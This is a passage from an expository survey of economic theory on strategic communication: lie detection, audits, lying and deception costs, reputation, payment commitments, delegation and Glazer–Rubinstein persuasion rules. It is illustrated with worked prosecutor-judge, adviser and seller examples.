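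| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Min and Ederer also find that better detection can hurt the receiver if the sender's commitment is only partial. The same can happen with no commitment if the detector checks every report. At p = 0.5, the judge does not believe "guilty", so the prosecutor calls guilty defendants innocent and hopes for a flag, which proves their guilt. The judge convicts the 150 who are flagged, and 85 percent of her verdicts are just. At p = 4/7, the prosecutor can win 60 percent of cases by calling everyone guilty, and the share of just verdicts falls to 70 percent.

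### When a caught lie costs something

Now suppose that each exposed lie costs the prosecutor F, measured in convictions, and that the auditor again checks only "guilty" reports. If the judge convicts after every "guilty" that survives the audit, calling an innocent defendant guilty earns the prosecutor (1 − p) − pF on average. Lying stops paying when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + F).

To make the prosecutor tell the truth, the auditor has to catch half of the lies if the penalty is as bad for the prosecutor as losing one conviction, or a tenth if it is as bad as losing nine. The prosecutor then wins 30 percent of cases.

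Below this rate, the penalty helps the prosecutor but not the judge. Suppose F is 2 and p is 0.2. If the judge trusted him fully, he would report every innocent defendant as guilty, and she would stop trusting him. In equilibrium, he lies about 54 percent of innocent defendants, and she convicts on half of the "guilty" reports that are not caught as false. He wins 30 percent of cases and loses half of that gain to penalties, but without a penalty he would get nothing. She reaches the just verdict in 70 percent of cases until p reaches 1/3, and in all cases from then on.

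*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) applies the same trade-off to students who report their own scores, between 0 and 1, on a home exam. The teacher can retest some of them, and a student caught lying gets −ξ. The teacher may guarantee everyone a grade of at least γ. The teacher retests a student who claims a score t above γ with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ), which makes the expected grade from any such lie exactly γ, which the student was guaranteed anyway. When t is 1 and γ is 0, the probability matches the prosecutor's formula.

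They prove that no scheme can retest fewer students without inflating grades more, as long as honesty is always a student's best choice and honest students never lose marks. If scores are spread evenly, a teacher who allows no inflation and has no penalty must retest everyone. A penalty of 1 cuts the share of students retested to 31 percent. With no penalty but a minimum grade of 0.5, the share is 15 percent.

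The teacher has to announce the retest rates and stick to them even though every student is honest. A judge who decides after each report whether to pay for an audit has no reason to check a prosecutor who never lies. Suppose an audit always finds the truth and costs her a tenth of the value of a just verdict. She is willing to audit only if at least 10 percent of "guilty" reports are false, so in equilibrium the prosecutor lies about 33 innocent defendants. If F is 1, she audits half of his 333 "guilty" reports.

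In *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, Sadakane and Tam (2022) find a similar pattern when the state has many values and the sender wants high actions. In the receiver's best equilibrium, senders with high states make precise, true claims, and senders with low states copy them. The receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders with intermediate states make a vague claim that she never inspects.

### Who can pass for whom

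The chance of getting caught usually depends on the lie. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied people who can tell some lies safely and cannot tell others at all. Suppose a 15-year-old can pass for 17 and a 17-year-old can pass for 19, but a 15-year-old cannot pass for 19 and nobody can pass for younger. A club wants to admit the 17- and 19-year-olds. If it admits everyone who passes for 17, the 15-year-olds get in too. If it admits only people who pass for 19, it gets exactly the guests it wants, but the 17-year-olds have to lie to get in.

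Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues give an example of this form in *Mechanism Design* (2012) and show that a truthful version costs money, because the club would have to pay the 15-year-olds to admit their age. The example is an exception to the revelation principle, a standard result that any outcome a scheme can achieve is also achievable by one in which everyone tells the truth. Green and Laffont's condition for the principle to hold is that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

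Caragiannis and colleagues also show that ruling out large lies may achieve nothing. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, with three or more candidates, a voting rule that lets any candidate win and never rewards misreporting must make one voter a dictator. They prove that this holds even if voters can misreport only by swapping two neighbouring candidates in their true ranking.

They then allow every lie but assume that each is detected with some probability. A liar who gets caught loses his payment and may also be fined. If every lie has some chance of being caught, large enough payments can support any decision rule. Suppose the auditor exposes 1 percent of false "guilty" reports. The prosecutor would stay honest for a bonus worth 99 convictions on every report not found to be false. A fine worth 99 convictions would also keep the prosecutor honest, so nobody would have to pay it.

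### The best test for each type

How easily one person can pass for another depends on what the checker asks for. To keep out 15-year-olds, the club should ask anyone claiming to be 17 to pass for 19. For a youth event, it should ask them to pass for 17, which 19-year-olds cannot do. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, therefore let the principal, the party making the decision, choose a pass-fail test after a person makes a claim. The person's true type determines the chance of passing, and anyone can fail on purpose.

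Suppose genuine students always pass test A and pass test B 80 percent of the time, while other people pass A 20 percent of the time and B 40 percent. A shop that offers a student discount could use A and reject a random fifth of those who pass. Students would then get the discount 80 percent of the time, as they would with B, but other people would get it only 16 percent of the time instead of 40. Ball and Kattwinkel call A more discerning for students. In general, the principal (here, the shop) may accept a fraction k₁ of those who pass A and a fraction k₀ of those who fail, with k₁ at least as large as k₀, since otherwise people would fail on purpose. A is more discerning for a type if some choice of k₁ and k₀ gives that type the same chance of acceptance as B does and gives no other type a higher chance than B does.

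If each type has a test that is more discerning than every other, the principal loses nothing by always using it. A single function then describes the whole testing system: α(B|A), the chance that someone of type A passes the test for type B. When honest people always pass their own tests, each type has such a best test exactly when

α(C|A) ≥ α(B|A) × α(C|B)

for all types A, B and C. A direct lie must work at least as often as two smaller lies in a row. When every chance is 0 or 1, this is Green and Laffont's condition. The club fails it, because the two small lies always work and the direct one never does. A system that catches every lie with the same probability p passes, since 1 − p is at least (1 − p)².

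Ball and Kattwinkel use this to find the best prices for a seller who can partly verify how much each buyer values a product. A buyer who fails the test leaves without the product and pays nothing. Selling to a buyer with value θ brings in revenue, but it also tempts buyers with higher values to claim θ, so the seller has to give them a discount. The temptation matters only as far as the lie would work. The net gain from selling to this buyer, called the virtual value, is

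φ(θ) = θ − (1/f(θ)) ∫ α(θ|ξ) f(ξ) dξ,

where f is the density of values and the integral runs over all values ξ above θ. Setting α to 1 gives the standard formula without verification, and setting it to 0 leaves θ itself.

Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the product costs nothing to make, and a buyer who understates his value by d escapes detection with probability e^(−λd). The seller serves every buyer whose virtual value is positive and charges more to those who report higher values.

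| Precision λ | Chance of passing after understating by 0.1 | Lowest value served, and price paid | Price at a value of 1 | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

This seller gains from any improvement in verification because it commits to the prices in advance and can adjust them gradually, whereas the judge gets nothing from auditing until p reaches 4/7.

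### Costs of lying as partial commitment

A sender may be reluctant to lie even if nobody audits him, because he would feel guilty or fears for his reputation. In Kartik's model of lying costs, a report further from the truth reduces his payoff more. Suppose the adviser with bias b loses k(m − θ)² by reporting m when the state is θ. Over most of the range, he exaggerates by less than b/k, and the receiver expects this and infers the true θ. Advisers with very high states run out of higher numbers to report, so they pool. As k grows, the exaggeration shrinks and the adviser reveals almost everything.

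For the prosecutor, high lying costs of this kind would mean winning only 30 percent of cases. But Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, show that a high cost can also give the sender his full-commitment payoff if he can state probabilities. Their sender is penalized for any gap between the probability he claims and the true frequency. The prosecutor could then accurately say "guilty with probability one half" about a group of 300 guilty and 300 innocent defendants. If he could only say "guilty" or "innocent", he could not avoid the cost without revealing everything.

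Guo and Shmaya tested a claim by the property website Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked in Cook County, Illinois, 53.1 percent had an accepted offer in that time. In their model, a sender who faces only a small penalty for gaps between claims and outcomes makes more extreme claims than he would under commitment, and the receiver acts on them only some of the time.

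In Eilat and Neeman's (2023) *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, the sender bears a cost for misleading the receiver, not for saying something false, so a lie that nobody believes costs nothing. The cost depends on how far the receiver's belief ends up from the belief that the message the sender was expected to send would have produced. Suppose the prosecutor's cost is k times this distance. Calling an innocent defendant guilty moves the judge's belief from 0 to some β, so the prosecutor refrains only if kβ is at least his gain from the lie. When k is between 1 and 2, a "guilty" report can mean that the defendant is guilty with probability 1/k, and the prosecutor wins 0.3k of cases. When k is below 1, the report can mean that the probability of guilt is one half, and the judge then convicts on it with probability k/2.

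| Cost of deception k | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 2 or more | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The judge does best when the cost of deceiving her is moderate. At a higher cost, the prosecutor is credible enough to mix innocent defendants in with the guilty. In the adviser's game, Eilat and Neeman show that a higher cost has the same effect as a smaller bias, so both sides gain.

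In Eilat and Neeman's model, nobody deceives in equilibrium, so the sender never incurs the cost of deception and always gains when it rises. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), the sender does incur penalties in equilibrium, and higher deception costs always leave him worse off. His messages become more informative, but the receiver's beliefs then respond more strongly to them.

### Promising to pay

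So far someone else has set the penalty for lying, but a sender can also set it himself, as a shopkeeper does by offering a refund on faulty goods. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies senders who cannot commit to a reporting rule but can commit, before they learn the state, to payments that depend on the state and the receiver's action. This requires someone to verify the state after the decision and enforce the payment.

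Suppose the prosecutor promises to pay a third party an amount he values as much as two convictions whenever the judge convicts an innocent person. He then reports truthfully and wins 30 percent of cases. If he valued the payment at less than one conviction, he would still lie, so the judge would acquit everyone.

The prosecutor can do better with a lottery. He publicly commits to a draw that leaves the contract blank with probability 3/7 and otherwise includes the penalty. Only he sees the result, because the judge would ignore his report if she knew the contract was blank. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor says "guilty" if the contract is blank and "innocent" if it includes the penalty. The judge hears "guilty" for 300 guilty and 300 innocent defendants, so she convicts, and he wins 60 percent of cases without ever paying the penalty.

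Geffner proves that such lotteries give the sender exactly his full-commitment payoff in any game with finitely many states and actions, if the payments go to a third party. The lotteries are easy to compute, but finding the best single contract is NP-hard even when the receiver has only two actions.

The receiver can promise payments too, such as a tip for a technician whose repair works, and the outcome then depends on who commits first. If the sender commits first, the two sides' total payoff is at least what the best single action would give them without any information, but an efficient outcome may be impossible. If the receiver commits first, some equilibrium is always efficient, though others may be worse than any in the original game. If both commit at once, their total payoff can also be lower than in every equilibrium without payments.

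## Can a reputation for accuracy replace commitment?

A prosecutor who has promised to pay for false convictions loses money when he lies. Even without such a contract, lying can hurt him if he needs judges to believe him in later cases. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study senders whose only reason to be honest is that later receivers may otherwise stop believing them.

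Suppose the prosecutor brings one case after another, each before a new judge. The truth about each defendant comes out after the verdict, so every judge can see all the prosecutor's past reports and which were false.

### What a public record is worth

The judges could believe the prosecutor until his first lie and ignore him afterward. Lying about an innocent defendant would win him one extra conviction now, but he would lose the average of 0.3 convictions per later case that honest reports would have won. If he values a conviction in the next case at δ times one today, the loss is worth 0.3δ/(1 − δ) convictions today. This is at least the one conviction he gains when δ is at least 10/13, or about 0.77. A prosecutor this patient tells the truth and wins 30 percent of cases, and every verdict is correct.

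The prosecutor would win 60 percent of cases if he could commit to calling 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty. Suppose the judges tolerate this rate of lying and ignore him only for a while after each lie. He must still be willing to report the other 4/7 as innocent, so he has to lose as much from being ignored after a lie as the one conviction he gains by lying. If he is very patient, he loses 0.3 convictions for each case in which the judges ignore him, so they have to ignore him for 3⅓ cases on average after each lie. In 1,000 cases in which they listen, he lies 300 times, and they ignore him in another 1,000. He wins 600 of the 2,000 cases, which is 30 percent again.

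No other arrangement does better. Let V be the prosecutor's highest expected discounted payoff. Since the prior is 0.3, some message must lead to an acquittal, and he must sometimes send it when the defendant is innocent. He will do so only if no other message is better for him, so he earns at most δV with an innocent defendant and at most 1 + δV with a guilty one. Therefore V ≤ 0.3 + δV, and his average payoff per case, (1 − δ)V, is at most 0.3 however patient he is.

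### Why the judges cannot allow the right number of lies

The loss arises because the commitment rule randomizes. It sometimes produces a false "guilty", so a judge cannot tell from one false report whether the prosecutor followed the rule. She could count the false reports in a long record, but this would not help her with her own case. If the record contained fewer false reports than the rule allows, he would report "guilty" in her case even if the defendant were innocent, so she would ignore his report.

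Best and Quigley prove that, barring coincidences, a patient sender with a public record earns his full-commitment payoff exactly when his best rule does not randomize. Under such a rule, each report either follows the rule or breaks it, so the threat of disbelief deters every breach and never has to be carried out. But by Kamenica and Lin's theorem, a sender whose best rule does not randomize has no use for commitment in almost all finite games.

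The adviser is an exception because his game is continuous. Reporting 0.12 too high would reduce his loss by 0.0144 once, but babbling from then on would increase it by 0.0833 per case. He stays honest if the discount factor δ is at least 0.15.

Best and Quigley's general formula lies between those for commitment and cheap talk. With a public record, the sender's payoff from a rule is the lowest payoff from any message he uses in each state, averaged over the states.

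| Sender | Cheap talk | Public record | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor (convictions) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Think tank (payoff) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Adviser (expected loss) | 0.0496 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

Errors in the record lower the prosecutor's average payoff. Suppose the later finding about each defendant is right with probability p. A lie is exposed only with probability p, so the punishment has to equal the loss of 1/p convictions to deter lying. He is also punished when he truthfully reports a guilty defendant and the later finding is wrong. His average payoff drops to 0.3(2p − 1)/p, which is about 0.27 when p is 0.9 and 0.2 when p is 0.75.

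### Records that show less

One remedy, Best and Quigley's "coin and cup" device, lets the sender see a random draw that the receiver sees only after she has acted. The prosecutor could draw a number from 1 to 7 and call an innocent defendant guilty only if it is 1, 2 or 3. The judge doesn't know the number when she hears "guilty", so she convicts. She then sees the number, and later judges can check whether the rule allowed the lie. The prosecutor wins 60 percent of cases without any punishment, provided that the later findings are always right.

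Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that a sender who reports his own draw would gain by misreporting it. The device therefore works only if he cannot hide or change the draw. Best and Quigley suggest time-lock safes and blockchains for this.

Their other remedy also works when the findings contain errors. An agency keeps the full record and tells each judge only whether the prosecutor's rating is good or bad. Every 1,000 cases, it tests whether he has made slightly fewer than 300 false "guilty" reports. If he fails, the agency rates him bad for a fixed number of cases, during which judges ignore him.

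Near the end of a block, the prosecutor may have unused lies left and call everyone guilty. A judge who knew this would acquit, but she doesn't know when the next test is due, so she can only go by his average behaviour, which justifies a conviction. Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can get arbitrarily close to his commitment payoff in this way. *Persuasion for the long run*, the version they published in 2024, shows more broadly that coarse summary statistics can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk.

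The agency must keep its promise to hide the details. Best and Quigley consider this a weaker assumption than sender commitment, because the agency has no private information about the cases and could publish the full history after each block. But the agency also decides how many lies to tolerate. If the findings are accurate, judges who see the full record can already get the truth, so hiding the details lets the prosecutor win more often and leaves the judges worse off. If the findings are poor, a full public record supports little communication, and a rating can help both sides.

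Best and Quigley point to a 2002 rule that made American brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60 percent of the total to 51 percent almost at once and to 42 percent by the following year, and prices responded more strongly to "buy" recommendations after the rule. These changes fit the model, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

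### Senders who might be following a rule

So far the judges have known that the prosecutor would lie whenever lying helped. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth while little is at stake, then lie once a lie is valuable enough.

Suppose the judges think there is a probability β that the prosecutor always tells the truth, and that otherwise he is an opportunist. As in the override model, the judges believe an opportunist who calls every innocent defendant guilty if 1 − β is at most 3/7. But his first lie reveals that he is an opportunist, since an honest prosecutor never lies.

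The prosecutor can do better if the judges think he may be a type that lies at a fixed rate, because a lie is then only weak evidence against him. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that a patient player can secure roughly what such a type would earn, in every equilibrium and however unlikely the type is at first. If he behaves as the type would, his opponents can mispredict him badly only a limited number of times, which hardly matters to a patient player. A type that lies in 40 percent of cases where the defendant is innocent would win 58 percent of all cases, so a patient prosecutor can win nearly that many.

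Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, use computation and proof to describe the sender's behaviour in his best equilibrium. When his reputation is very high, he lies in every bad case and receivers still trust him. Below that level he randomizes, and in the lowest range he lies more often as his reputation improves. A lie damages his reputation and an honest report of bad news repairs it, so he can be indifferent between the two without receivers having to ignore him for long stretches. Assuming that a better reputation leads to more lying, Mathevet and colleagues prove that a patient sender's early behaviour almost matches that of a committed one.

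They also find that the best type to imitate is not the one closest to the commitment rule. If the type is too close, a sender with a given patience does no better than he would with no type to imitate, unless his reputation is already extremely high. The prosecutor example suggests why. Suppose his reputation is 0.5 and he lies as often as judges will tolerate. If the type lies 20 percent of the time, his reputation rises to 0.70 after an honest "innocent" and falls to 0.23 after a lie. If the type lies 40 percent of the time, his reputation rises only to 0.53 or falls only to 0.47, and he also needs a reputation of 0.95, rather than 0.71, before he can lie every time and still be believed.

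A reputation for accuracy does not last. Mathevet and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that receivers eventually learn the sender's type. A patient sender has collected most of his gains by then, but receivers who arrive later face a sender with no reputation to protect.

### Reluctant liars

Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, questions whether anyone would mechanically randomize at a fixed rate. In his model, every prosecutor is tempted to lie, but some dislike lying more than others. Each false report lowers a prosecutor's payoff by as much as losing c convictions would, where c is below 1 and known only to him.

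If the judges knew c, he could win an average payoff of at most 0.3. If they don't, a patient prosecutor's highest equilibrium payoff is

0.3 × [1 + (C − c) / (0.6 + 0.4C)],

where C is the highest cost that the judges think possible. The probability of that cost makes no difference, as long as it is positive. The judges need only make lying unprofitable for the most reluctant liar, who gains just 1 − C from each lie. They can therefore ignore the prosecutor less often, and a prosecutor who doesn't mind lying benefits. The table shows his case, with c = 0.

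| Highest lying cost that judges think possible | Share of cases in which they ignore him | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

As C approaches 1, he gets his full-commitment payoff. But to get it, he has to lie more than reluctant liars do, which would reveal his type. In Pei's equilibria, reluctant liars sometimes lie too, so judges learn slowly and he can rebuild his reputation after using it up. No type follows the commitment rule throughout.

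An opportunistic prosecutor can be worse off if the judges think he may be so ethical that no conviction would tempt him to lie. Moderately ethical prosecutors could imitate such a person, which limits how often they are willing to lie in equilibrium and leaves the opportunist with fewer liars to hide among.

These are the highest payoffs that an equilibrium can give, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's result holds in every equilibrium. Pei's approach does not rule out equilibria in which reputation achieves nothing.

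### Receivers who misread the record

A sender can also lose trust while keeping his promise. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025), the sender commits to a rule, but receivers suspect that his messages may be uninformative. They compare his rule with an uninformative one that produces the same message frequencies, and switch to believing the uninformative rule if it fits the record sufficiently better.

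Suppose 30 percent of a seller's goods are good, and his test passes all of these and 3/7 of the bad ones. Buyers learn the quality only of what they buy. An uninformative test would pass 60 percent of everything, so each bad purchase multiplies its likelihood relative to the seller's rule by 1.4, and each good purchase multiplies it by 0.6. If buyers switch to believing the test is uninformative once this ratio reaches 1.2, a bad first purchase is enough. They then stop buying and, because they learn nothing more, never start again. The chance that this happens at some point is at least 59 percent, so a very patient seller can expect to sell at most 24 percent of his goods. He would sell 30 percent by revealing everything, since Ko proves that buyers would then never switch.

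A sender can sustain the commitment rule if the action they want the receiver to take doesn't reveal the state. A patient sender can also sustain it if every action reveals the state, as when judges eventually learn whether each verdict was just.

In *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026), buyers trust a seller's record too much. They treat the platform's score as the seller's true honesty rate, but the score includes every honest disclosure of bad quality and leaves out undetected lies.

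A score of this kind would let the prosecutor exceed the commitment payoff. Suppose the record catches half of his lies, and judges convict if his score is at least 4/7. He can then call 60 percent of innocent defendants guilty and still meet the threshold, because for every 100 innocent defendants the score counts 40 honest reports and 30 detected lies. He wins 72 percent of cases, but only 58 percent of verdicts are just. Judges who knew the detection rate would require a score of 0.73, which would return his win rate to the commitment payoff of 60 percent.

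In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, buyers differ in their tolerance for bad goods. All of the seller's gain from managing his score comes from undetected lies, so it disappears if buyers correct for them. When the score changes slowly, he also gains nothing from building it up and then exploiting it, unless demand is seasonal. Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers follow a fixed rule, and they don't claim that the rule is an equilibrium.

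### What a reputation needs

Most of these results require the truth to come out, since repetition without feedback does not help the prosecutor if each judge always takes her best action. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) finds an exception when receivers see past messages and think the sender may be committed to a rule. He can then gain a reputation for how often he sends each message, but not necessarily for when he sends it. This is enough if, with those frequencies fixed, the rule is the only assignment of messages to states that is best for him. The prosecutor does not meet this condition because he does not then care which states get which messages, but a small penalty for lying would make him prefer the rule.

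The sender also has to care about the future, and more so when a lie is worth more. If one case were worth ten convictions to the prosecutor, even the permanent loss of trust would deter him from lying only if δ were at least 0.97. If everyone knew which case was his last, the public record alone would support no trust. He would lie in the last case, so the judge would ignore him whatever his record, and he would have nothing to lose by lying in the case before it.

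The prosecutor's identity has to persist for his reputation to keep him honest. The same issue arises for an AI system that its developer can retrain or rename. If the prosecutor could start again under a new name, judges would have to treat newcomers as badly as known liars. A very patient prosecutor would stay honest if judges ignored every newcomer's first four cases, but this would mean ignoring honest newcomers too.

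Finally, he must not be able to edit the record. If he could delete any case, every judge would see a record without lies and learn nothing from it unless she knew how many cases were missing. The record does not have to be long, though. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studies a seller who may be a type that always makes an effort, and buyers who see only how often he did so in his last few sales. In a natural class of games, a patient seller can secure the payoff from constant effort even if buyers see only one past sale. A longer record can leave buyers worse off. If a seller shirks once in every 20 sales and buyers see the last 20, they see one lapse and infer only a 5 percent chance that he will shirk on the next sale, so they keep buying and he keeps shirking.

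## Does it help if the receiver commits to a decision rule instead?

In most of the games so far, the receiver reads the message and then takes the action that looks best to her. She could instead announce in advance how she will respond to each message and keep to it. The judge who stops convicting once the prosecutor has used up his 600 "guilty" reports follows such a rule, as does the teacher who announces retest rates. Such rules sometimes make the receiver act against her own judgement, so they help her only if they improve what the sender tells her.

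### Letting the adviser choose, up to a limit

Bengt Holmström posed this problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). The receiver cannot pay the sender or check what he says, and can only commit in advance to how she will respond to each message. Since the sender can send any message in any state, her rule amounts to a menu of actions from which he picks. Letting him choose directly from that menu gives the same result, which is why economists call this delegation.

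If the menu contains every action, the adviser with a bias of 0.12 always picks θ + 0.12. The receiver then loses 0.0144 in every state, which is much better than the 0.0352 she loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Wouter Dessein compared these two options in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). He found that a manager does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. In the adviser's game, the receiver's loss in a cheap-talk equilibrium with N intervals is

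1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two or more intervals, the last term alone is at least b², which is her loss under full delegation. So whenever the adviser could tell her anything useful through cheap talk, she would do better to let him decide.

She can improve on this by removing the highest actions from the menu, because that can only push the adviser's choice down, against his bias. Removing actions from the middle makes her worse off. If she removes a stretch of length 2d, an adviser who wanted an action in the gap chooses whichever end is nearer, and he is equally likely to move up or down. His action is still 0.12 too high on average but now also varies around that average, so her loss in these cases rises from b² to b² + d²/3.

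Let the highest action on the menu be c. The adviser takes θ + b as long as this is below c, and takes c for every θ above c − b. The receiver's expected loss is

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The derivative of the receiver's expected loss with respect to the cap c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. With b = 0.12, the best cap is 0.88, and her expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0121. An adviser who observes any θ between 0.76 and 1 chooses 0.88, which is also the average θ in that range.

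| Bias b | Loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium | Loss under full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.88 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing, but letting the adviser choose any action up to a cap halves the receiver's loss. The cap falls as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.5, the adviser would always choose the cap, so the receiver does no better than by choosing 0.5 herself.

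### Why she would want to break the rule

When the adviser picks the cap of 0.88, the receiver has no reason to overrule him, because she would choose the same action given what she has learned. When he picks anything lower, she is tempted to overrule him. If he picks 0.52, for example, she knows that θ is 0.40 and would rather choose 0.40. But if he expected that correction, the game would be cheap talk again.

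The receiver therefore has to bind herself to the rule. In Dessein's model, the manager cannot promise to respond to advice in a particular way, but she can give up the right to decide. A firm that lets its department heads approve any expense below a fixed amount is using a menu with a cap. Repeated dealings can also hold the receiver to the rule. Overruling the adviser raises her payoff by 0.0144 once, but a permanent return to cheap talk lowers it by 0.0231 per decision, so she follows the rule if her discount factor is at least 0.38.

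Each side would rather that the other made the commitment:

| Who commits at b = 0.12 | Receiver's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (cheap talk) | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Adviser, to revealing everything | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Receiver, to full delegation | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Receiver, to a cap of 0.88 | 0.0121 | 0.0046 |

The average action is 0.5 if the adviser commits, because the receiver learns θ and then chooses the action she likes best. It rises to 0.59 if the receiver commits, because her rule gives the adviser part of the upward shift he wants.

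Offering a menu doesn't help the judge, because the prosecutor would pick the same item whether or not the defendant was guilty. A receiver can sort senders with state-independent preferences only if some of them can show her evidence that others cannot.

### Which arguments to accept

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked what a listener should find persuasive when the speaker can show only some of his evidence. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), the speaker always wants the listener to say yes. The listener, who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, announces in advance which pieces of evidence will persuade her.

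Suppose the speaker has taken two tests, and his percentiles are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to accept him if the two percentiles add up to at least 1, but he can show her only one of them. If she accepts anyone who shows at least 1/2, she wrongly accepts a quarter of all speakers. The best rule is to require at least 2/3, which reduces her errors to one sixth of all speakers, including those she wrongly rejects.

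No rule does better, and the proof compares speakers who can show the same score. The receiver should accept a speaker who scored 0.6 on both tests. But a speaker with 0.6 and 0.27, whom she should reject, can show the same first score, and one with 0.27 and 0.6, whom she should also reject, can show the same second score. If she accepts a 0.6 on either test, she wrongly accepts at least one of these two, and if she accepts it on neither, she wrongly rejects the first speaker. Half of all possible speakers can be divided into trios like this, each with at least one error, so she makes the wrong decision in at least one sixth of cases.

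The listener does not need to commit to this rule. Suppose a speaker who cannot show 2/3 on either test shows one of his scores at random. If she sees a score v below 2/3, she knows the other is too, and the chance that they add up to at least 1 is 1.5v − 0.5. This is less than one half, so she wants to reject him. If she sees a score v of 2/3 or more, and the speaker chose which test to show without looking at the other score, that chance is v, so she wants to accept.

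Glazer and Rubinstein's other example shows how arbitrary a good rule can look. Five facts each support the speaker with probability 1/2, and the listener wants to accept if at least three of them do. He can show her only two. If she accepts any two supporting facts, she makes mistakes in 10 of the 32 possible cases. If she accepts only two neighbouring facts, such as the second and third, she makes mistakes in 5. She does better still if she divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two and requires both facts to come from the same group. Anyone with three supporting facts has two in one group, so she never rejects a speaker wrongly, and she accepts wrongly in only 4 cases. She would follow this rule even without committing to it, because a speaker who shows one fact from each group reveals that he has no third supporting fact.

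They prove that the listener never needs to randomize her answer. If at least half of the speakers who get the rule's lowest acceptance probability above 0 deserve a yes, she can raise that probability to the next level the rule uses. Otherwise, she can lower it to 0. Neither change increases her errors. They also prove that the listener is willing to follow any optimal rule after hearing the speaker.

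Randomizing does help in Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier model, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), where the listener chooses what to check. The speaker makes a claim about two aspects of his case, and she can verify only one. If he knew which one, he could lie about the other. By choosing at random, she can get him to tell her about both.

### Deciding after seeing the evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can only accept or reject. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) let the receiver choose a reward of any size, which every sender wants to be as high as possible. They found that, under natural conditions, the outcome is the same whether the receiver commits to her rewards in advance or chooses them after seeing the evidence.

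In the earlier example, the value is uniform on [0, 1] and the sender, a seller, can prove it with probability 0.75. If the receiver's loss is the square of her error and she decides after seeing any evidence, she estimates 1/3 when the seller is silent.

Now let her fix a reward s for silence in advance. She will pay the proven value to anyone who proves more than s. She cannot get the others to show their proof unless she pays them at least s, and then the proof is of no use to her. Her expected loss is

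0.25 × [1/12 + (s − ½)²] + 0.75 × s³/3.

The first part comes from sellers without proof, and the rest from sellers who hide it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.75s² + 0.5s − 0.25 = 0,

which is the equation for the equilibrium threshold when p is 0.75. Its positive solution is again 1/3, and her loss is 0.037 either way.

Suppose the buyer slightly raises s, the amount she pays silent sellers. The higher payment helps her if s is below their average value and hurts her if it is above. Some sellers also switch from showing proof to hiding it, but their values are very close to s, so she pays them almost the same as before. Her best s is therefore the average value of silent sellers, which is also what she would pay if she decided afterwards.

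In the adviser's game, the switchers do matter. Suppose the receiver raises her response to the high message from 0.63 to 0.64. The cut between the messages moves up from 0.26 to 0.265, and advisers between the two cuts switch to the low message. She chooses 0.13 for them, which is much closer to what she wants than 0.64. Her loss falls from 0.0352 to 0.0347. But once the adviser has sent the high message, she would rather choose an action lower than 0.64.

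An earlier version of the paper, by Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), illustrates the general argument with a dean who sets a professor's salary. Half of professors have no evidence of their market value, which is 60 on average. A quarter have good news that proves a value of 90, and a quarter have bad news that proves 30. The dean wants to pay each professor his value. If he decides after seeing what the professor discloses, he pays 90 for good news and 50 for silence, because professors with bad news stay silent too.

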